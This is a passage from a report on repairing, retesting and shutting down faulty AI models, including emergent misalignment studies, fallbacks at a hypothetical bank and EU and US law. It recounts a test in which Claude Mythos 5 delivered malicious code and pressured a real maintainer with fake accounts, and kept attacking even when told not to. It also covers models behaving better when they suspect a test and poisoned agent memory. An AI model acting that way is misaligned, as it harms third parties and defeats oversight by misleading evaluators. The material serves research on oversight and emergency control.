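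Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a small amount of further training on good data can reverse emergent misalignment. They first trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and measured its misbehaviour on 44 prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money. Then they trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, or at most 140 examples, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 per cent, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the share to 0.5 per cent.

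To explain this, the OpenAI researchers compared the model's features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, before and after the bad training. The most important one, which they called the "toxic persona", usually responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. On their account, the model had already learned such characters from its original training text, and the insecure code made it draw on one of them. A little good training stops the misbehaviour but presumably leaves the character in the model.

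*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) supports this picture for a different fault. Training a model on harmless material can accidentally make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The paper reports that 10 safety examples restored the refusals after training on 100 harmless samples, and 50 restored them after training on 5,000. Even without retraining, forcing each answer to begin with an apology cut the success rate of harmful requests from about 86 to 35 per cent in one version of Llama 3.1. A fixed opening teaches the model nothing about safety, so most of what it needed to refuse must have survived the harmless training.

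On a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that some kinds of misbehaviour were still above normal levels after 180 steps of retraining. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. So a developer who doesn't know where a fault came from may suppress its most visible effects and leave the original behaviour in place. The researchers say their result applies only to this type of misalignment. They had also created the fault themselves, so they knew its cause and had a test that revealed it, which may not be true of a company in an emergency.

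The apparent speed of the repair may also be partly misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first the results were even more encouraging than OpenAI's. Forty good examples greatly reduced misbehaviour, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. This does not overturn OpenAI's result, which came from a different model and different data, but developers should check whether their corrective examples differ from the bad ones in some superficial way that the model could learn instead of the intended lesson.

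### Faults that hide or come back

A repaired model can pass its tests and still have the fault under particular conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation to retrain models that had learned to write insecure code. The retrained GPT-4o looked almost perfect on the standard questions. But with a system prompt to format each answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure-code training, it gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, compared with none for the original GPT-4o.

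That is about one answer in 240, and the retraining had clearly helped a lot. How much the remaining bad answers matter depends on the scale of use. If a coding service sent the model a million similar prompts a day, it would get about 4,100 bad answers, while the model would still pass the developer's standard tests. A developer that knows what the faulty training material was can check for this by adding cues from it to the test questions.

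Later training can also undo a repair. Developers go on adjusting their models after fixing them, and so do customers who adapt a model to their own work. The 2026 studies disagree about how serious this is:

- *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) treated models for following cues in the prompt and then gave them 125 steps of harmless training. In the Gemma models, each treatment lost between 19 and 45 per cent of its benefit. But an untreated model drifted the same way, and once the researchers allowed for that, they could not distinguish the relapse from chance.
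- *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness. The second stage changed them much less than the first had.
- *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested direct edits to the weights. Further training could reverse the change in behaviour even though it never reversed more than 2 per cent of the edit itself.

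The last result shows that an engineer can't confirm a repair still works by checking that the edit is still in the file. The developer has to repeat the behavioural tests after every later change to the model.

### Starting again from an earlier version

A developer can return to a checkpoint saved before a fault appeared instead of correcting the faulty model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that this checkpoint may come surprisingly late in learning the task. A model trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned on unrelated questions, but one stopped at step eight had learned the task and stayed aligned. In other cases, training had to stop 75 to 87 per cent of the way to full performance to avoid misalignment. A company that saves frequent checkpoints can therefore sometimes keep most of an update's benefit without its side effects.

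An experiment with the code of self-improving agents supports the same conclusion, though it did not involve changing weights. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), language models tried to repair 42 faulty agent programs over six rounds. When they edited the current, faulty program, 14 were still unsafe at the end, compared with only one when they went back to the original each time. Repairers tend to keep parts of a faulty version, which makes it a poor starting point.

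Restoring an earlier version is less useful if the fault has spread beyond the version it replaces. Agents increasingly save notes and reusable skills as they work. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants false records in an agent's memory and the agent turns them into a skill. 80 per cent of these attacks still worked after the records were deleted. If Birch's agent had written itself a note that angry customers always get refunds, it would still read the note even if the developer restored last month's weights.

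Retraining may also fail to repair the fault even if the developer removes most of the bad training material. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. When insecure code made up a fifth of the training material, 22.3 per cent of answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, compared with 0.41 per cent when the good training came afterwards. A team that hurriedly filters out most of the suspect data and retrains could end up with a model whose fault is harder to find than before.

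American regulators sometimes make a company delete its models and start again, but as a remedy for unlawfully used data rather than as a safety measure. The purpose is to stop the company from benefiting from that data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading people about how it used their pictures. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closer to a safety measure, because Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, but the duty to delete models still depended on the photos used to develop them.

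| | Ordered deletion | Emergency retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | How the company got the data | What the model does |
| Would it apply to a harmless model? | Yes, if the data were unlawful | No |
| Would it apply to a dangerous model built on lawful data? | Usually not | Yes |
| Speed | After an investigation, often years after the breach | Hours to months |
| The old weights | The company destroys them | The developer keeps them as evidence |

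A deletion order can conflict with emergency controls. It would destroy weights that the American shutdown bill would require companies to preserve. If it covers every model built with the disputed data, it may also destroy the earlier versions needed for a rollback. A company that retrains from scratch on lawful data has satisfied the regulator, but it has not shown that the new model is any safer.

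### Better behaved, or better at recognising tests?

Whichever repair the developer chooses, it needs to know whether the repair worked. An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how hard that can be. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no resulting real-world harm.

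Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for the Institute without an internet connection. In long tasks, an agent works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The quickest of the five repairs, adding an instruction to the system prompt, might therefore fail too, although the model might follow an instruction there more reliably than one in a summary.

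When the researchers asked it directly, Mythos 5 often answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person. A developer therefore can't test a repair by asking the model about the old behaviour. The developer has to give the model a long, difficult task again and watch what it does.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
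|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two zeros at the bottom, GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. It did not attack, mostly because it predicted the attack would fail, so it might attack if the attack were easier.

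The drop from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 may not show a successful repair, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree on the reason. None of these models was an emergency fix, but a developer would make the same comparison after an emergency, between an older version that misbehaved and a newer one that seems not to.

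Retraining could lower a model's measured failure rate without repairing the fault. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, the developer measures a failure rate of 4.9 per cent. If retraining changes only how often the model recognises tests, raising that to 90 per cent, the measured rate falls almost tenfold to 0.5 per cent, while customers still see a failure rate of 5 per cent.

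The developer can look separately at the runs in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also examines internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that affect a real choice, in 43 per cent of test transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changed behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

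### Before the model goes back into service

A repaired model should at least pass a replay of the incident that took it offline. But passing is weak evidence if the developer trained on that incident, so some of the tests should use variants and cues that the repair team has never seen. The tests should include long tasks as well as questions, and should cover abilities and safeguards that worked before the repair, because GPT-4o's flattery came from a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement. Misbehavior in a simulated test should still count as a failure if the model explains that nothing there was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend this because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse when its target was a real person.

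The developer should also examine the model's internal activity where possible. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training material was bad, although ordinary tests still showed no misbehaviour. Checking such features could reveal an incomplete repair, though it works best for faults whose internal signs researchers already know.

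Someone must also have the authority to keep the model offline even if the only reason is that something seems wrong. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is indirect and user tests look good.

Haste weakens most of these checks, first by limiting the number of tests. If failures occur at random, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that a model fails less than once in every 1,000 tasks. In general, the number of runs needed is about three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. If each run takes six hours and the developer can do 500 at once, the full test takes 36 hours. A team that has to finish in 12 hours can complete only 1,000 runs, and even if none fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. With 10,000 agents each doing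 one task a day, that could mean 30 failures a day.

Repeated attempts at repair make it more likely that a bad one will pass the tests. If each bad repair has a 10 per cent chance of passing and a team tries five, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one passes. If the team also uses each failure to decide what to train on next, the model may learn to pass those tests without the fault being fixed. The developer can reduce this risk by holding back a final set of tests that the repair team never sees and running it only once.

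The last check is to return the repaired model to service gradually. OpenAI now plans to let some users volunteer to try certain new versions before everyone else gets them. A repaired model could likewise go first to customers whose work a mistake would not seriously harm, with the previous version or another fallback ready to take over again. Real work will expose some faults that testing missed. However, OpenAI became convinced that GPT-4o was flattering people only after a weekend of use by the whole public, and a small group of volunteers might need much longer to notice a rarer fault.

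## What happens to those who depend on a system that is shut off?

Repairing and retesting a model can take days, and its customers still have work to do in the meantime. People who use a chatbot for recipes can open a cookbook instead. But if an ambulance service uses a model to decide which crew to send, shutting it off without a replacement leaves callers waiting. Abruptly stopping a model that balances supply and demand on part of a power grid could cause a blackout.

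Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition in which a failed system does the least harm. A lift's safe state is to stand still, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until somebody lands it. Shutting off the same AI model can be safe for one customer and harmful for another. The developer often doesn't know which customers would be harmed, so customers have to work out their own safe states.

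### Failing closed, failing open and reduced service

A system fails closed if it blocks everything when part of it breaks. On 2 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI spread to the program that checks whether customers have made too many requests. According to OpenAI (2026), its coding tool Codex then rejected requests from customers who were within their limits, until engineers worked around the fault about 50 minutes later.

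A system fails open if it lets everything through when it stops working. PayPal's fraud filter failed open in August 2025, when the company sent banks a wave of direct debits (payments collected straight from customers' accounts) without checking them for fraud. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* reports that many banks responded by freezing all PayPal payments for a time. Merchants received their money late. A German newspaper put the blocked payments at more than €10 billion, though Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* quotes a banking source who gave a wide range of lower figures. It is unclear from the reports whether PayPal's filter used AI, but an AI filter could fail in the same way.

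Reduced service lies between the two, with the system doing less but keeping the most important work going. When OpenAI had a long outage in June 2025, the customer-service software company Kustomer warned of errors in its AI agents, its automatic summaries and the tools that help staff write replies. Pingoru's *Kustomer incident* (2025) records that the problem lasted almost eight and a half hours and classes it as minor, presumably because staff could still read and answer messages themselves.

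Failing closed makes sense where a wrong action is worse than a delay, as with Birch's refunds, and failing open where a delay is worse and mistakes are easy to correct. Neither works for ambulances, so the service needs a simpler method, such as having dispatchers send the nearest free crew on the map. An operator should make this choice separately for each use, before anything goes wrong.

### What a workable fallback needs

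A company with no fallback for an AI system may have a kill switch but be unwilling to use it. In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026), two employees of Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, argue that the switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't disable a failing system because essential work would stop.

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, has covered much of this in guidance for the banks and lenders it supervises. It published a draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, in June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, it issued the guidance on 3 December. The draft's definition of a model is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that a lender uses to set interest rates.

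| What a fallback needs | What can go wrong without it | What the Indian draft asks for |
|---|---|---|
| A list of where the model is used | Staff stop one use and miss three others | An up-to-date inventory, including which models depend on each other |
| A named person with authority to stop it | Managers argue while the harm continues | A recorded owner for each model, and "kill-switch arrangements" |
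| A tested substitute | The substitute fails on the day | Manual work, a replacement or a back-up, but no explicit test |
| Staff who still know the manual process | Nobody can do the work by hand | Overseers with enough expertise to challenge and override the model |
| A rule for return to service | The fault comes back with the model | Fresh validation and approval after a material change |

The draft's main weakness is that it doesn't explicitly tell banks to practise stopping an AI model or working without it, though it does tell them to check how the model behaves under unusual or hostile conditions. A bank could write "manual processing" in its continuity plan and never discover that it has too few people to do it. EconoTimes reports that the December guidance still calls for controls that let people suspend or deactivate AI systems, but its report doesn't mention drills.

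Manual skills also disappear without anyone deciding to drop them. If a fifth of a department leaves every year, only about a third of those who did the job before automation are still there after five years. The draft requires overseers to be able to disagree with a model's decision, which is a different skill from making thousands of decisions without the model. Staff can probably keep the skill of working without the model only through regular practice, which takes working time.

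A bank that buys its model from another company may not have the authority to stop it. Duffus and May point out that an owner named by the bank has no real power if the supplier's contract does not grant it. They recommend terms that require prompt notice of incidents and of changes to the model. The Indian draft adds "continuity and exit arrangements", which matter if a stop becomes permanent.

There is little evidence of how many firms have any of this working, and figures on tested shutdowns are especially hard to find. Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 American banking professionals, and about 72 per cent named either kill-switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. The survey measured how prepared people felt, not whether their banks had ever stopped a model, and Wolters Kluwer sells help with the problem.

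### A bank's fraud screen, from alarm to restart

Cedar, a hypothetical bank, handles a million card payments a day. About 1,000 of them are fraudulent, at an average of $200 each. An outside supplier's AI model scores every payment and normally refuses 0.5 per cent of them, including 90 per cent of the fraudulent ones.

At nine on Tuesday morning, the supplier's latest update reaches Cedar, and the model starts refusing 6 per cent of payments. It catches as much fraud as before, but it also refuses genuine payments for petrol and groceries. Cedar can leave the model running, approve every payment, refuse every payment, or switch to an older program that follows fixed rules. That program catches only 60 per cent of fraud and refuses 1 per cent of genuine payments.

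| Cedar's choice | Fraud that gets through in a day | Genuine payments refused in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model, for comparison | $20,000 | 4,100 |
| Leave the faulty model running | $20,000 | 59,100 |
| Approve everything (fail open) | $200,000, and more once criminals notice | None |
| Refuse everything (fail closed) | None | 999,000 |
| Use the older rules (reduced service) | $80,000 | About 10,000 |

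If Cedar's only way to stop the model were to refuse every payment, stopping would hurt about 17 times as many customers as the fault does. With the older rules ready to take over, stopping is clearly better, because the rules let through $60,000 more fraud a day but spare about 49,000 customers.

Cedar's threshold is a refusal rate of 2 per cent, and the alarm sounds at ten past nine. The duty manager, whom the plan authorises to stop the model, spends ten minutes checking that there is no real wave of fraud and then gives the order. Two minutes later the rules replace the model. By then the model has refused about 840 more payments than usual, assuming payments arrive evenly through the day. Staff begin contacting the affected customers.

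The automatic switching that makes large AI services hard to stop could also have prevented Cedar from stopping its model. If Cedar's copy of the model stops responding, software sends payments to a second copy at another site, which has the same faulty update. Cedar's engineers must therefore be able to mark the model as deliberately stopped, so that the software sends payments to the rules instead. The trade publication A-Team Insight argues that trading, settlement and compliance systems often share infrastructure, so a firm that can't isolate one faulty program may have to choose between leaving it running and cutting off services that work properly. The article bases this on how such systems work and gives no figures on how often it happens.

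The inventory shows that the same model also screens applications for new accounts, so staff process those by hand. They also review payments that the rules refuse. Cedar has 30 trained reviewers who can each check 20 payments an hour, or 4,800 in total in an eight-hour day, but the rules refuse about 10,600, so the reviewers start with the largest. A drill would have revealed this shortage in time for Cedar to train more people or relax the rules for small purchases.

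The supplier restores the previous version that afternoon, but Cedar's engineers test it before reconnecting it. They use last month's payments, for which they know the right answers, and the payments the faulty version wrongly refused that morning. On Wednesday the model scores live payments while the rules still make the decisions. Cedar's written policy allows a restart only if the model refuses less than 0.7 per cent of payments and catches at least 85 per cent of known fraud, and two managers approve. On Thursday morning the model decides a tenth of payments, and by evening it decides them all. The rules remain on standby for a week in case the fault returns.

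Two days on the older rules cost Cedar about $120,000 in extra fraud, plus staff time. That is far less than the cost of refusing every payment, so the stopping rule implies that Cedar can stop on weaker evidence.

### Outages as unplanned tests

An accidental outage leaves an AI service's customers with much the same problem as an emergency shutdown. The examples below cover only some outages and come from OpenAI's reports, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and two pages by the outage tracker IsAIDownNow, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) and *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

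| Date | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 June 2025 | About 15 hours | At the peak, about 35 per cent errors for ChatGPT users and 25 per cent for companies that connect their software to OpenAI's models |
| 2 June 2026 | 2 hours 15 minutes | ChatGPT logins and conversations failed for some users, and Codex refused valid requests |
| 3 September 2026 | Up to about three and a half hours for some Grok services | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages |
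| 23 November 2026 | 1 hour 18 minutes | Requests to many Claude models produced errors |
| 25 November 2026 | 4 hours 24 minutes | Some users had errors in ChatGPT and related services |

None of these outages stopped a service for everyone, so they were milder than a full shutdown. But if a customer's software switches to a fallback only when the model stops responding entirely, it may not react when one request in four fails. Cedar would need to set a separate threshold for errors.

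The 2025 outage also shows how little a customer can do to speed up a restart. A routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. Engineers received alerts immediately but didn't begin rebuilding the servers until about two and a half hours later, and full recovery took until the next afternoon. OpenAI says that a lack of emergency tools for restoring the connections lengthened the outage, and that it planned regular recovery drills.

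A fallback that could last a day would have covered every outage in the table, but it might not have covered the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, which lasted 19 days. Cedar's reviewers could work overtime for a weekend but not for three weeks. A plan should therefore also specify how long the fallback can last and what the company will do after that.

### When many firms use the same model

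If only Cedar stops its fraud model, a customer whose card fails can try a card from another bank. But if 40 banks use the same model and the developer withdraws it, they all switch to cruder rules on the same morning. A customer may then find that cards from two different banks fail, and criminals can look for weaknesses in 40 fallbacks at once. Banks that planned to hire temporary reviewers will compete for the same people.

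The Indian draft asks banks to consider the risks of relying on a few model providers, including changes that a provider makes to its model. This is useful, but no bank can solve the problem alone, because each may have good reasons to choose the best model on the market and can't see how many others have chosen it. The draft asks each bank to keep an inventory for its own management, so the central bank would have to combine those inventories to find the models that much of the sector shares.

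One remedy is a contract with a second supplier, but its value depends on whether the two suppliers' models fail independently. Suppose each model is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Both will be down together for less than an hour a year if their failures are unrelated, but for more than nine hours if a tenth of each model's downtime comes from a shared cause.

Rival services can fail from the same cause. During the overlapping outages of 3 September, SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed a failure at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents a data centre from the same group for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. A connection is plausible, but Xinhua reports that no public information confirms a common cause, and OpenAI blamed a routing error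 for its first fault that day. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three companies' services to fail at once.

Another model from the same developer is an even weaker backup. On 23 November, Anthropic's status page listed errors in Fable, Sonnet, Opus, Mythos and Haiku at the same time, so switching between them might not have helped.

A second supplier may not have enough capacity for everyone either. If a supplier with half the market stops, and its customers divide evenly between two rivals with a quarter each, both rivals' traffic doubles within minutes. A bank can reserve capacity, but it has to pay for it even if it never uses it.

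The replacement may also have the same fault as the original. Two models can make the same mistake if the bank adapts both with the same mislabelled payments or gives both the same badly written instructions. Models from different developers can also share dangerous tendencies. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios, replacing Claude Mythos 5 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have roughly halved the attempts to deliver malicious code, but not ended them.

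Before relying on a second model, a bank should therefore run it on the cases the first got wrong. It should also keep at least one fallback that works differently, such as fixed rules or trained staff. Cedar's old rules are much worse at catching fraud than any modern model, but an update from an AI supplier can't change them.

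## Do existing laws already require these controls?

Cedar voluntarily set a threshold, authorised a duty manager and kept its old rules on standby. An opponent of a new shutdown law could argue that other companies must already do much the same, because governments have passed several AI laws since 2024. Checking that claim means asking whether those laws require a stop function, whether anyone must test it, who can order its use, and whether anyone must plan for recovery.

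### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest candidate for an existing law that requires these controls. *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to let the people overseeing it interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems are those used as safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring.

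The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some room to argue about what it requires. Article 14 doesn't mention testing the stop button. The Act's article on risk management requires providers to test high-risk systems against the Act's design requirements before sale, and that presumably includes the button. But no article requires the customer to practise using it. An employer could buy hiring software whose stop button worked in the supplier's tests and never check whether its own staff know where the button is.

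Birch's refund agent isn't on the high-risk list, so Birch wouldn't need a stop button. Cedar wouldn't need one either, because the list's entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection. If Cedar were in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law for the financial sector, would come closer to requiring it to hold drills. Since January 2025, that law has required banks to test their plans for computer failures at least once a year, whether or not the computers run AI.

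For high-risk systems, the AI Act specifies when companies must stop. Under *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. *Article 20* requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act. If a system is dangerous but complies with the Act, Article 20 requires the provider only to investigate and inform the authorities.

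The Act is weak on recovery. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but they may also use another method and have no backup.

### How quickly officials can act

*Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. In an ordinary case, 22 days could therefore pass before officials act, even if everyone meets their deadlines. A fault that does $20,000 of harm an hour, like Alder's, would do about $10.6 million of harm in that time.

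Article 73 also affects emergency retraining. During an investigation, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A provider that wants to retrain quickly should therefore notify them first and keep a copy of the faulty weights.

Officials who discover a dangerous system themselves can act under *Article 79*. They evaluate the system and, if it breaks the Act, order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, they can take provisional measures to get the system off the national market. They have had this power since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. But using it depends mainly on finding a breach, and most of the rules that a high-risk system could break don't apply yet.

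The European Union postponed those rules in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for listed purposes such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include the stop button requirement, the provider's duty to recall and the user's duty to suspend. The regulation explains that technical standards were late and that some countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

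Older systems may stay exempt for longer. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool on 30 November 2027, it can keep selling that tool without a stop button until it changes the design significantly. A competitor that launches a similar tool three days later has to comply from the start. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### What the EU can do about a frontier model

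The models behind ChatGPT and Claude fall under a separate chapter of the Act, on general-purpose models, which does not require a stop button. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and following the EU Code of Practice is one way to show that they do. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The law firm Freshfields notes that this duty is separate from the one in Article 73.

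The Commission can also "request" under Article 93 that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider fails to comply, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's powers under Article 93 are poorly suited to an emergency. The article sets no deadline and doesn't say what kind of incident would justify a recall. The Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The fine, at three per cent of a year's turnover, is also only about 11 days' worth. A company that earned everything from one model could in theory keep it running for a month, pay the fine and come out ahead on revenue, though a real company would also have to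 consider its reputation and further legal trouble.

Restricting, withdrawing and recalling are all ways to take a product off the market, so they seem unlikely to work on an unreleased model in an internal test, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Commission could more plausibly ask for "mitigation measures", but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk.

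The Digital Omnibus adds another route by putting the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT. The Office can investigate, inspect premises, and order a system's withdrawal or recall. It would normally have to give the company at least ten working days to respond first, though EU product law allows an exception for urgent dangers. To enforce an order, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or €5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion. A company that gets more than 5 per cent of its revenue from the system would lose more revenue by stopping it than it would pay in penalties.

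### California and New York

American state law mainly requires developers to publish how they manage risk. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must explain how they test for dangerous abilities, what precautions they will take and how they respond to serious incidents. Zhang and colleagues report that developers must tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and within 15 days otherwise. The maximum penalty is $1 million.

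New York's RAISE Act, which has nearly identical text, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and raises the maximum penalty for a repeat violation to $3 million. Zhang and colleagues think the two laws are fairly secure because overriding them would generally take an act of Congress.

Neither law requires a stop function or lets officials order a shutdown. California officials could learn within a day that a model was putting lives at risk and still have to ask the developer to switch it off. However, the laws can make a voluntary promise binding. If a developer's published framework says that it will test its kill switch every quarter, California can penalise the developer for not doing so. This gives developers a reason to leave such promises out of their frameworks.

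A stronger California bill, Senate Bill 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 but did not become law. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Large data centres would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

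The bill covered training and any copy the developer controlled, so it would have applied to a model in internal testing, which the proposed AI Kill Switch Act might not cover. It did not cover copies outside the developer's control, so developers could still have released open-weight models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object specifically to the shutdown clause, but SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, does not include it.

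### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen to rely on companies' promises instead of rules. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

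The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

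The companies have since agreed to a 31 December deadline for setting up internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The accord's usefulness in emergencies will depend on those standards. If they call for a timed shutdown, which SB 53 does not require, the companies would have to demonstrate one and auditors could watch it. The auditors will check only that a written procedure exists if that is all the standards call for.

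| | Must a stop function exist? | Must anyone test it? | Who can order a stop? | Must anyone plan for recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes | Probably before sale, but no drills afterwards | The provider, the organisation using it, or the authorities | No, a backup is optional |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | No | The Commission, by a request backed by fines | No |
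| California's SB 53 | No | No | No official | Only by publishing how the developer responds to incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | No official | Much as in California |
| White House accord | Depends on the January standards | Depends on the January standards | The companies themselves | Depends on the January standards |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | No set drill | The developer, or perhaps a court | No, but it had to consider disruption |

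No law required OpenAI to build Control Room, and none requires the company to keep it working, so the claim that no new mandate is needed is wrong for frontier models.

### Automated trading

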